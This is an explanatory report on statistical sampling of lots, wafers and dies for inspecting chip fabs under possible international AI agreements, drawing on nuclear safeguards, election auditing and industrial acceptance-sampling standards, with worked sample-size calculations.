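# Statistical sampling of lots, wafers and dies in chip fab inspections

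## What a fab produces and what inspectors would sample

Statistical sampling means examining a random selection from a large collection and drawing conclusions about the rest with a known chance of error. Manufacturers use it to control quality, auditors to check accounts, and nuclear inspectors to confirm that a state still holds the uranium and plutonium it has reported. If an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) required countries to report or limit their production of advanced chips, inspectors could use sampling at semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs, the factories that make the chips. A large fab can make more than a million advanced chips a month, and some of the most conclusive tests destroy the chip. Inspectors would therefore have to test a sample and state how likely it was to expose cheating.

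The mathematics of statistical sampling is old and well understood, but its use in fab inspections is largely untested and depends on how chips are made.

### From wafer to chip

A fab works on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that measure 300 mm across in modern plants. Machines build many copies of the same circuit, called dies, side by side on each wafer. After the wafer leaves the fab, other machines cut the dies apart and package each one into what most people call a chip.

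The circuit is built layer by layer. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and exposes it through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. Other machines then etch, deposit or implant material where the pattern allows. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017) gives 20 to 30 such rounds as normal for a wafer, and leading-edge chips now take more. According to the definitions in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), products of the same technology share around 90% of their process flow, the full sequence of operations, and products of different technologies share around half. An inspector who followed a wafer from machine to machine would therefore learn rather little about which of two products of the same technology it would become, because they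 differ mostly in their masks, and so in the pattern on the wafer.

Wafers move through a fab in groups called lots, usually of 25. Each lot travels in a carrier, which in modern fabs is a sealed plastic box called a front-opening unified pod. Lots return repeatedly to the same types of machine, on a route that can be several kilometers long, according to *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016). Automated vehicles move the lots, and storage units called stockers hold those that are waiting. Engineers can also put a lot on hold, stopping it partway through the process.

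A product's cycle time is the time it takes to go through all its steps, commonly some months for an advanced chip. A fab therefore contains lots at every stage of completion, and the wafers it finishes in March are usually ones it started months earlier. According to *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), wafer fabrication accounts for more than 75% of the total cycle time. After fabrication, a probe station tests the dies while they are still on the wafer, some wafers wait in a store called a die bank, and then come cutting, assembly and a final test. The best time to sample is probably between the probe test and cutting, because the circuit is complete, the operator has recorded which dies work, and the dies are still together on a numbered wafer.

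That number is usually a code laser-engraved near the wafer's edge. The fab's software logs it with the lot number as the wafer moves through production. These records would be a good basis for a declared list, the operator's itemized statement of lots and wafers from which inspectors draw their sample. They are weak evidence of what a wafer is, since the operator controls both the engraving and the software. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recounts a smuggling case in which the defendants, having already shipped servers illegally to China, showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers.

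Some wafers in a fab never become product. The fab runs test wafers to check that its machines are clean and correctly adjusted. It uses engineering lots to try out a new design or a process change, and some of these lots carry fully working chips. It also scraps wafers that break or that a machine processes wrongly, sometimes a whole lot at a time. On the wafers that are finished, some dies fail the probe test; the fraction that pass is the yield. All of these losses and uses are normal in an honest fab, but they are also the obvious places for a dishonest one to hide undeclared chips, because each gives an innocent reason why silicon went in and no declared chip came out.

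### What a sample could test

The most basic claim that inspectors can check by sampling is that a wafer carries the product declared for it. An inspector would pick a wafer from the list, ask to see it and compare its circuit with the declared design. A wafer that carries chips other than those declared is a hidden wafer, whether the operator mislabeled it or left it off the declaration.

The comparison is harder at some stages of production than at others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a chip's function is difficult to tell from its outward characteristics, but they expect inspectors to recognize current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory is a separate component added during packaging, so inspectors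 examining a bare wafer would have to rely on the circuits alone.

An operator may name the right product but misstate its quantity, either by miscounting the wafers in a lot or by understating the yield. If the operator reports 30 good dies on a wafer that has 33, three chips go unreported, and a check of the design would not reveal them. To detect either kind of misstatement, inspectors would have to count wafers and repeat some of the probe tests.

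Inspectors can use a sample to check an operator's claims that wafers were destroyed only if the fab keeps its scrap until they can examine it, or if they watch the destruction. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts any broken or surplus AI chip as working until the responsible body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission. Nuclear inspectors have met the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, warns in its glossary that an operator can use unverified entries for discards and waste to make the accounts balance after a diversion.

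Inspectors who sample from a list will miss anything the list omits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches other measures to address this gap: instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on purchases of materials, searches for undeclared machines or secret rooms, and continuous monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the fab. Sampling would complement these measures but could not replace them.

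Sampling is poor at finding a single bad item. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on malicious circuits in chips, gives the example of a batch of 100,000 chips, 50 of which contain such a circuit. Destroying and examining 8% of the batch gives roughly a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 50 (a direct calculation puts the necessary share nearer 9%). If only one chip were bad, inspectors would have to destroy 99% of the batch to have the same chance of finding it. Sampling therefore suits inspectors who want to detect cheating on a significant scale and can accept missing an occasional bad chip.

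### What the proposals for AI agreements ask of fabs

Proposals for AI agreements mention fab inspection fairly often but give few details. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detail on what an inspection would cover. Inspectors would check that a fab builds the agreed control features into its chips, has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorized production or distribution. They would use visits, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and Scher and Thiergart think all this could be ready in under a year. Separately, experts would compare a "small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" with the approved design to make sure that nobody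 has built in a way around the controls. The paper does not specify the number.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at fabrication and follow each AI chip until it is installed in a declared data center. Where this tracking is not feasible, production would stop. The parties could also cap total annual output, and the declared quantities would then matter as much as the declared designs. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring feasible because the industry is so concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. But the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

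Two other large reports mainly concern computation in data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. One of its subgoals, however, is to show that nobody holds a hidden stock of AI chips, and a fab that under-reported its output would be a natural source of one. Koopmanschap and Barten count the other report, Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), among the three that include fab inspections.

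*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) names two rules that inspectors might verify at a fab: a maximum number of chips and a restriction to authorized designs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers special processors inside AI hardware that would enforce an agreement. In its scheme, each chip would go to a randomly chosen testing facility, and a random sample would undergo detailed imaging. An attacker would have to corrupt both the production line and the random assignment, and still hope that the imaging missed the altered chips.

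None of these proposals appears to give a sample size for a fab. The closest figure is a rough estimate for chips already in use, from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. If the world held 2.5 billion relevant chips and a serious violation required 10,000 of them, inspectors would need to examine 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the violation required 100,000 chips, they would need to examine 58,000 a year. The paper's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify fab output without interrupting production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and out of the machines. If they can't, costs could be much higher.

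The gap is not very surprising, because nobody can calculate a sample size before deciding how many undeclared chips would matter, and most of the proposals do not yet specify that number.

No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to provide for fab inspections. The most recent candidate, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 on protecting AI supply chains, sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither China nor Taiwan is on the list.

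### The vocabulary of nuclear safeguards

The terms for designing a sample come mainly from nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. IAEA inspectors have spent decades drawing random samples from lists that the inspected party wrote, and they have to allow for a state falsifying those lists. Factory quality control uses the same mathematics, but it looks for accidental defects rather than deliberate concealment.

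The definitions below follow the IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary, with examples from a fab in place of nuclear ones.

| Term | Meaning | Example in a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Stratum | A group of similar items that inspectors sample as a unit | All finished wafers of one product |
| Selection probability | The chance that the sample contains at least one hidden item | The chance of drawing one or more hidden wafers |
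| Identification probability | The chance that a test recognizes a hidden item once it is in the sample | The chance that a microscope image reveals the wrong circuit |
| Detection probability | The chance that inspectors both draw and recognize at least one hidden item | The two chances above in combination |
| False alarm probability | The chance that inspectors flag an honest operator | A smudged image leads to an accusation |
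| Attributes test | A test with a yes-or-no answer | Does this die match its declared product? |
| Variables test | A measurement on a continuous scale, for comparison with the declared value | How far is the measured yield from the declared yield? |

To detect a hidden wafer, inspectors must both select it and identify it, so a large sample only partly makes up for a poor test. Suppose a sample has a 90% chance of including exactly one hidden wafer and otherwise includes none, and the test recognizes a hidden wafer 80% of the time. The detection probability is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If the sample includes two hidden wafers and the test's errors are independent, the chance of recognizing at least one is 96%.

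The IAEA's common verification levels of low, medium and high correspond to desired detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. According to its glossary, the actual probability may be lower because it also depends on how well the test identifies a defect.

For false alarms, the IAEA generally chooses a small probability, such as 1%. Applying that figure to each test is very different from applying it to a whole inspection. If each test of an honest wafer independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, an inspection of 100 honest wafers would produce at least one false alarm about 63% of the time. Here "false alarm probability" always means the chance of a false alarm for the fab as a whole.

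### A model fab

The worked examples use an imaginary fab that finishes 40,000 wafers a month in 1,600 lots of 25. Each wafer has room for 60 large dies, half of which work. These round figures are assumptions to keep the arithmetic simple, and real fabs differ widely in capacity and yield.

On these assumptions, a wafer gives 30 good dies and a lot gives 750. The month's output is 2.4 million candidate dies, of which 1.2 million are good. An operator who slipped one full lot of undeclared chips into that output would gain 750 working chips from 1/1,600 of the month's production. An inspector who drew one wafer at random would have a 0.06% chance of picking one from that lot.

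## Setting the detection goal and calculating the sample size

The parties to an agreement have to settle two numbers before inspectors can calculate how many wafers to draw. The first is the goal quantity, the smallest amount of undeclared output that the inspection must be able to detect. The second is the highest chance of missing that amount that they will accept. Both are political choices as much as technical ones. The calculation is well established in nuclear safeguards and election auditing, and only the numbers put into it are specific to the fab.

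### How many undeclared chips would matter

The IAEA's counterpart to a goal quantity is the significant quantity, which its glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive device. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in processing.

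Chips have no threshold comparable to the few kilograms of plutonium needed for a bomb, because computing power is useful in any amount and becomes more useful as the amount grows. The parties would therefore have to decide how much undeclared computing power would defeat the purpose of their agreement, for instance by allowing someone to train a model above an agreed size.

Election auditors have a neater way of setting their goal, which fab inspectors might partly copy. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, start from the least fraud that could have changed the result. Suppose a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts of equal size, and nobody would dare to alter more than 20% of the votes in any one precinct. Moving 20% of a precinct's votes between the two candidates changes the gap between them by 40% of that precinct's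 vote. Fraud could therefore have produced the 1% margin only if it affected at least 10 precincts, so auditors need a sample that would probably include at least one of them. A fab has no margin of victory, but inspectors could reason backward in the same way if the agreement stated how much extra computing would count as a serious breach.

The worked examples assume a goal quantity of 30,000 AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the computing for large AI models. This round number is an illustration, not a recommendation. If each accelerator needs one large die, the operator must hide 30,000 good dies. At 30 good dies per wafer, that is 1,000 wafers (40 full lots), or 2.5% of the model fab's monthly output.

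Inspectors should convert chips to wafers carefully, because a cheating operator would want to hide as few wafers as possible. The IAEA's technical manual on statistics (1982) says that someone who diverts material does best to falsify the fewest items, each by the largest possible amount. Inspectors should therefore plan for the most efficient concealment that is realistic. An operator who could pick wafers with 40 good dies would need only 750 of them, and one whose wafers had no bad dies would need 500.

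Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this difficulty. The IAEA's methods assume that all the items in a group held the same mass of material before any diversion (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*). That simplification is reasonable for fuel assemblies built to one specification, but probably less so for wafers, whose yields differ from wafer to wafer and improve as a process matures.

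Detection also depends on the accelerator's design. Some accelerators contain two large dies, and 30,000 undeclared accelerators of that kind would take up 2,000 wafers, which would make them easier to find.

A goal quantity also needs a period of time. The IAEA bases its timing on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimates in its glossary are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. For chips, the equivalent would be the time needed to package the dies, build them into servers and put them to use. The examples use one month. If the goal were 30,000 accelerators a year, an operator could reach it by hiding about 83 wafers a month, and inspectors would have to judge the year's samples together.

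### How sure inspectors need to be

The IAEA's verification levels of 20%, 50% and 90% reflect how dangerous the material is. In *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, Geist (2017) says inspectors usually aim for 90% with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could use directly in a weapon, and 50% with low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium. The usual level for verifying seals on these less dangerous materials is 20%.

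For its own stocks, the US Department of Energy instead keeps the detection probability fixed and varies the goal quantity. Wendelberger describes the rules in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*. Inspectors must always have 95% confidence, but the share of defective items that they must be able to detect ranges from 3% in the most sensitive category to 10% in the least sensitive. An agreement on chips could use either approach and require a higher detection probability or a smaller goal quantity for advanced accelerators.

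Whether a 90% chance of detection is enough depends on whom the inspectors are trying to deter. The IAEA glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though deterrence is expected to increase as detection improves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A 90% chance of exposure would probably stop such an adversary, and 50% might. A government that expected a decisive advantage from the hidden chips could well accept a higher risk of exposure.

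Raising the chance of detection takes fairly few extra wafers. In the model fab, with 1,000 hidden wafers, a 90% chance of detection takes a sample of 92 wafers, a 99% chance takes 184 and a 99.9% chance takes 276. Each tenfold cut in the chance of a miss adds 92 wafers to the sample.

### Deriving the sample size

These figures come from a simple question: if some wafers are hidden, how likely is a random sample to contain none of them?

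If an inspector draws three wafers at random from a list of ten, eight clean and two hidden, the first is clean with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are clean, so the second is clean with probability 7/9. If that one is also clean, the third is clean with probability 6/8. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 47% chance that the inspector misses both hidden wafers.

For a list of N wafers, D of them hidden, and a sample of n, the same reasoning gives:

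chance of a miss = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the hypergeometric distribution's formula for drawing no hidden items, and it applies when items are not put back after each draw. Each clean wafer drawn makes the next one slightly more likely to be hidden, so the chance of a miss falls a little faster than it would if inspectors put each wafer back.

The formula gives the chance of a miss for a known sample size, n. Inspectors instead need to find the n that makes this chance acceptably low, and the formula has no simple rearrangement that gives it. A computer can try successive values of n until the chance is low enough, but there is also a good shortcut, which Aslam and colleagues derive by exchanging the roles of the hidden items and the sampled ones.

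In the small case, instead of asking whether each drawn wafer is clean, ask whether each hidden wafer escapes the draw. Three of the ten wafers are in the sample, so the first hidden wafer escapes with probability 7/10. The second must then be among the six unsampled wafers out of the remaining nine, which has probability 6/9. The product is again 47%. In general there are now D factors, one for each hidden wafer, and none of them is larger than 1 − n/N. The chance of a miss therefore cannot exceed (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself D times. Setting that limit equal to the accepted chance of a miss, β, and solving for n gives the formula that the IAEA uses:

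n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up to a whole number

Here N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of hidden items that make up the goal quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them, such as 0.1 for a detection probability of 90%. Because the formula is based on an upper limit, the sample it gives is never too small, provided that D is right, the draw is random and the test is free of errors.

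The IAEA manual applies the formula to a store of 12,000 items at a fuel fabrication plant, each holding 20 kg of uranium. The goal is to detect the diversion of 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 items completely to take that much. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05 and the formula gives 469.87, so inspectors check 470 items, about 4% of the store.

Geist gives a much smaller example, a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies that each contain 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity is 75 kg, or 14.4 assemblies, which inspectors round up to 15 because a dummy replaces a whole assembly. For a 50% chance of detection, the formula gives 4.5, so they measure five assemblies and count all 100. The full hypergeometric calculation shows that measuring five gives a 56% chance of including a dummy, because rounding matters when the sample is this small.

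### How accurate the formula is

The IAEA formula slightly overstates the sample, because it treats every hidden wafer as having the same chance of escaping as the first. The same manual contains a closer approximation, which can be called Jaech's correction after J. L. Jaech, one of the statisticians who worked on the manual:

n = 0.5(1 − β^(1/D))(2N − D + 1)

When rearranged, the corrected formula is the original with N replaced by N − (D − 1)/2. As the hidden wafers escape detection one after another, the number of places available falls from N for the first to N − D + 1 for the last, and the replacement value is the average over that range.

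Aslam and colleagues derive the same expression for elections. They prove that it never gives too small a sample and that, before rounding, it exceeds the true minimum by at most half the natural logarithm of 1/β, or about 1.2 items at 90% confidence and 1.5 at 95%. The uncorrected formula can be off by up to twice as much. In their example of 400 precincts with 10 corrupted, the exact minimum at 95% confidence is 103 precincts. Jaech's correction also gives 103, and the uncorrected formula gives 104.

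IAEA statisticians have reached much the same conclusion for nuclear inspections. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact method gives either the IAEA's sample size or one to three items fewer in all cases relevant to safeguards. They find it appealing where samples are expensive.

For the model fab, the IAEA formula and the exact calculation give nearly the same sample size. With 1,000 hidden wafers and a 90% detection probability, the formula gives 92 wafers and the exact calculation 91. With 100 hidden wafers, the figures are 911 and 910. Inspectors might still want the correction for a small group of wafers in which a large share could be hidden, especially if the test destroys each wafer. The IAEA manual also recommends the correction for calculating the chance of a miss from a given sample size, because the simpler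 formula can considerably overstate that chance.

### Why the number of hidden wafers matters most

The table shows how many of the model fab's 40,000 monthly wafers inspectors need to sample under the IAEA formula. The calculation assumes that the test is perfect and that inspectors draw individual wafers from the full list. Drawing whole lots requires a different calculation.

| Hidden wafers | Working dies on them | Sample for 20% detection | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 90% detection |
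|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 9 | 28 | 92 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 90 | 277 | 911 |
| 10 | 300 | 883 | 2,679 | 8,227 |
| 1 | 30 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 |

If the number of hidden wafers falls by a factor of ten, the sample must grow almost tenfold, as long as it remains a small part of the whole output. The sample must be large enough to contain, on average, enough hidden wafers that finding none would be surprising. For a 90% chance of detection, that average has to be about 2.3. Inspectors therefore need 92 draws when one wafer in 40 is hidden, and about ten times as many when one in 400 is hidden.

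Auditors use a version of this as a rule of thumb, which Rivest (2006) calls the Rule of Three in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*. For 95% confidence, the sample should be large enough to contain three bad items on average. The calculation is easy to do mentally, but it overestimates the required sample size when the sample is a large share of the whole. For 400 precincts with 10 corrupted, it gives 120 instead of 103.

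A fixed percentage of output is therefore not a sound sample in itself. California, for example, required election auditors to check 1% of precincts. Aslam and colleagues object that a 1% sample gives 95% confidence only if there are at least 300 bad items to find. In the model fab, a 1% sample is 400 wafers. If an operator had hidden 1,000 wafers, this sample would almost certainly detect it, but would be more than four times larger than necessary. The chance of detection would fall to 63% if 100 wafers were hidden and to 10% if ten were. An agreement to inspect 1% of all wafers would not establish how many wafers an operator could hide without being detected.

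When the detection goal is a fixed share of output, the fab's size barely affects the required sample size once the population is large. For a goal of 3% at 95% confidence, Wendelberger's tables give a sample of 63 items for a population of 100, 94 for 1,000, 98 for 10,000, and 99 for any population from about 14,000 up to 10 million. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

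A goal quantity for chips would more naturally be a fixed number than a percentage of output. If a fab made 80,000 wafers a month instead of 40,000, inspectors looking for the same 1,000 hidden wafers would have to draw 184 wafers rather than 92. If the agreement set the goal at 2.5% of output, the sample would stay at about 92, but the larger fab could hide up to 60,000 accelerators before reaching the goal. This seems a good reason to define the goal quantity in chips and let the sample grow with the fab.

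The sample size also depends on the assumptions used to convert chips to wafers. If the operator could fit 30,000 good dies on 500 perfect wafers, the sample for 90% detection would double to 184. Inspectors who are unsure of the yield can plan for the smaller number of wafers, which in this case adds 92 tests a month.

Shavit applied similar reasoning in 2023 to chips already installed in data centers. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network it was working on, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips for traces of a forbidden training run. The chips used in that run correspond to the hidden wafers. In Shavit's calculation, inspectors would need to check roughly the same fraction of the total stock for any run of a given size, and a smaller fraction for a larger run. The scheme also depended on monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could stockpile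 chips without inspectors knowing. Sampling at the fab would be one way to do this monitoring.

### Allowing for imperfect tests

The calculation so far assumes that inspectors recognize every hidden wafer they draw. According to the IAEA glossary, nuclear inspectors often make the same assumption about yes-or-no tests to keep the calculation simple, though some of their sample sizes allow for mistakes.

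Suppose the test detects a hidden wafer 80% of the time. One wafer in 40 is hidden, so each draw has a 2.5% chance of picking a hidden wafer but only a 2% chance of detecting one. The chance of detecting none in 92 draws is 0.98^92, or about 16%, so the detection probability drops from 90% to 84%.

To restore the detection probability, inspectors can calculate the sample as if the fab had only 800 hidden wafers, the average number that the test would identify. Putting D = 800 into the IAEA formula gives a sample of 115. Dividing the original sample by the identification probability gives the same result: 92/0.8 = 115. If the test identified only half of the hidden wafers, the sample would be 184. This shortcut works well as long as the sample is a small part of the output, but it fails when very few wafers are hidden. With a single hidden wafer, even testing all 40,000 would give only an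 80% chance of identifying it.

The 80% figure can mean two different things, and inspectors should know which applies. The test may fail at random, for instance because one image in five is too blurred to read. Testing the same wafer twice would then raise the chance of recognizing a hidden wafer to 96%. Even so, testing new wafers is usually a better use of effort. Testing each wafer twice would require 96 wafers and 192 tests, while testing each wafer once requires 115 wafers and as many tests. Repetition makes sense mainly when obtaining a wafer is much more expensive than testing it.

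Alternatively, the test may work on 80% of hidden wafers and always fail on the rest, perhaps because those carry a circuit that closely resembles the declared one. Repeating the test would then not help. The sample of 115 is still right if the operator hides wafers of both kinds in that proportion. But an operator who knew the weakness would hide only wafers that the test cannot recognize, and the detection probability would be zero at any sample size. An identification probability measured on ordinary wafers in a laboratory is therefore likely to be too high for a fab whose operator is trying to deceive inspectors. Inspectors would do better to measure it on wafers that a skilled team has disguised.

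### What a clean sample proves

Suppose inspectors draw 92 of the month's 40,000 listed wafers, their test is reliable, and every wafer drawn matches its declared product. If 1,000 or more of the listed wafers had been hidden, the inspectors would have had at least a 90% chance of finding one. More briefly, they can say they are 90% confident that fewer than 2.5% of the wafers are hidden, which is close to Wendelberger's wording for nuclear stocks.

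A clean sample does not prove that nothing is hidden, and the smaller the violation, the more likely the same sample is to miss it. If the operator had hidden 500 wafers, the sample would have had a 68% chance of exposing the violation. With 100 hidden wafers, the chance would have been only 21%, and with ten, enough for 300 accelerators, about 2%. A clean sample also provides no evidence about wafers missing from the list.

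They also cannot say that there is a 90% chance that the fab is honest. The 90% is the chance that the inspection would catch a cheating fab, and it doesn't account for how likely cheating was in the first place. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that the fab was equally likely to have hidden 1,000 wafers or none. After a clean sample, the observer should put the chance of cheating at about 9%. An observer who had been 90% sure of cheating should still put it at 47%, and one who had thought it only 10% likely should put it at about 1%. Governments that trust each other to different degrees can therefore reasonably disagree about what the same clean result means, though they should be able to agree on what the inspection would have caught.

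The calculations all assume a zero-acceptance plan, in which a single confirmed hidden item counts as detection. The IAEA manual uses this rule because it keeps the sample as small as possible. But finding one hidden wafer does not show that the operator has reached the goal quantity. Aslam and colleagues make the same point about elections: if auditors find a corrupted precinct, they cannot confirm the result, but they have not shown that the wrong candidate won, and they usually respond by investigating more widely.

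In the model fab, if inspectors found one hidden wafer in a sample of 92, the month's output could contain anywhere from about a dozen to more than 2,300 hidden wafers, at 95% confidence. The wafer could come from a lot that someone mislabeled by mistake, or it could be part of a large diversion. A sample designed to detect cheating is too small to show how much occurred. The IAEA manual leaves the next step open but mentions checking every item in the group, letting the operator correct the records before another inspection, or estimating how much material the discrepancy could represent. An agreement on chips would need to settle the next step in advance, because the operator will dispute the finding and the remaining wafers may soon leave the fab.

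## What factory quality-control sampling can and cannot supply

Manufacturers have sampled their products for decades, using published tables familiar to any fab. Inspectors can't use most of the plans in them unchanged, because those plans suit a buyer who will accept a few bad items from a supplier that is trying to make good ones. An operator who hides wafers could keep the number small enough to stay within that tolerance.

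### How acceptance sampling works

Industry calls the method acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a fixed number of items from a batch, counts the bad ones and accepts the batch if the count does not exceed a limit called the acceptance number. The standards call the batch a "lot", but it can be much larger than a fab's lot of 25 wafers. The model fab's entire monthly output could count as one batch.

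The chance that an inspector rejects a good batch is called the producer's risk, and corresponds to a false alarm. The chance that the inspector accepts a bad batch is called the consumer's risk, and corresponds to a missed violation. According to FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, a United Nations guide for the food trade, sampling plans often set the producer's risk at 5% and the consumer's risk at 10%.

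Neither figure is very informative without definitions of "good" and "bad". The acceptance quality limit (AQL), which older documents call the acceptable quality level, is the worst average quality that the buyer will tolerate over a long series of batches. A batch at the AQL usually passes. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is the share of bad items at which a batch has only a 10% chance of passing, as EESemi's *LTPD* explains.

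An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of accepting a batch against the share of bad items in it. The curve starts at 100% for a perfect batch and falls as the batch gets worse, with the AQL near the top and the LTPD near the bottom. Treaty inspectors care mostly about the bottom of the curve. The model fab's 92-wafer sample, designed to detect 1,000 hidden wafers, has an LTPD of about 2.5%.

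The main international standard for yes-or-no tests is ISO 2859-1. Its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), replaced the 1999 edition. ISO 2859-1 and its American counterpart, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, both derive from the US military standard MIL-STD-105. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), the current text of Z1.4 dates from 2003 and was reaffirmed in 2018, and a revision is planned.

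ISO 3951 and ANSI/ASQ Z1.9 cover sampling plans based on measurements. In a typical plan, the inspector accepts the batch if the sample's average is enough standard deviations inside the specification limit. This takes fewer items than yes-or-no inspection, because each measurement shows how close an item came to failing. FAO lists a plan that needs 29 measurements for an LTPD just under 10%, and a yes-or-no plan that needs 50 items for an LTPD just over 10%. The smaller sample size depends on the measurements following a known distribution, usually the normal distribution. Wafers carrying a different product would probably form a separate cluster, and a few of them would barely move the average.

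### A standard plan in the model fab

Suppose inspectors applied ISO 2859-1 to the model fab's monthly output with an AQL of 1%. QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) gives a sample of 500 for a batch of 35,001 to 150,000 items at the usual inspection level. The standard's acceptance number for that sample is 10, so the inspectors would pass the fab if they found ten or fewer hidden wafers.

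If the operator had hidden 1,000 wafers, the sample would contain 12.5 of them on average. About 29% of the time, it would contain ten or fewer and the fab would pass. Under a zero-acceptance plan with the same 500 wafers, the fab would pass about three times in a million.

The table shows the chance that the fab passes under each of these plans and under the zero-acceptance plan with 92 wafers. It assumes a perfect test and a random draw of individual wafers.

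| Hidden wafers | Working dies on them | 500 drawn, up to 10 allowed | 500 drawn, none allowed | 92 drawn, none allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | almost 100% | 28% | 79% |
| 400 | 12,000 | 99% | 0.6% | 40% |
| 800 | 24,000 | 58% | 0.004% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 29% | 0.0003% | 10% |
| 1,600 | 48,000 | 1% | below 0.0001% | 2% |

For a violation at the goal quantity of 30,000 chips, the 92-wafer plan is about a third as likely as the standard plan to miss it, and it samples less than a fifth as many wafers. The standard plan does better only when the violation is well above the goal quantity.

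A sampling plan can allow some bad items and still work. ASTM (1988), a standards body, reproduces a stricter military plan with an AQL of 0.65%, which samples 500 items, accepts up to seven bad ones and has an LTPD of 2.4%. It would detect 1,000 hidden wafers about 93% of the time. The tolerance also protects honest fabs from failing over accidental errors. If an honest fab mislabeled 40 wafers a month by accident, a zero-acceptance sample of 500 would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and a sample of 92 about 9% of the time. The plan that allows seven would almost never fail such a fab, but it needs 500 wafers to reach roughly the same detection probability as a zero-acceptance plan with 92. Investigating each mismatch before calling it a violation seems an easier way to protect an honest operator.

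An agreement that only told inspectors to follow ISO 2859-1 would leave the sample size largely open. For 40,000 wafers, the standard's table gives sample sizes from 8 at the most lenient inspection level to 800 at the strictest. If 1,000 of those wafers were hidden, a sample of 8 would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. The table also gives the same sample size for 140,000 wafers as for 40,000, so a fixed number of hidden wafers would be much easier to conceal in the larger output.

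### How chip makers qualify their products

Chip makers often use zero-acceptance plans to qualify a product, that is, to show that its design and manufacturing process are reliable enough to sell. The two best-known sets of rules come from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, and the Automotive Electronics Council, whose standard for integrated circuits is AEC-Q100. For the main stress tests, both typically require testing 77 chips from each of three production lots, with no failures. The total of 231 chips is also the zero-acceptance sample size for a 1% LTPD in the older military table that EESemi reproduces.

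Military and aerospace chips follow a US specification called MIL-PRF-38535. Analog Devices' *Aerospace Qualification Tests per Group D, MIL-PRF-38535* is one qualification plan under it. Most of the plan's test groups, which include thermal shock, vibration and exposure to salt, use 15 chips and allow no failures. If all 15 pass, that gives 90% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of such chips would fail.

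These samples can be small because the manufacturer expects chips from one process to behave alike. That expectation is reasonable when testing reliability, but it doesn't help inspectors find hidden wafers. Suppose an operator had filled 40 of the model fab's 1,600 monthly lots with undeclared chips. If inspectors drew three lots at random and tested 77 chips from each, they would have only a 7% chance of picking at least one of the 40 lots. If they instead drew 231 wafers at random from the whole month's output, they would have a more than 99% chance of picking at least one wafer from those lots.

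### What a cheating operator could exploit

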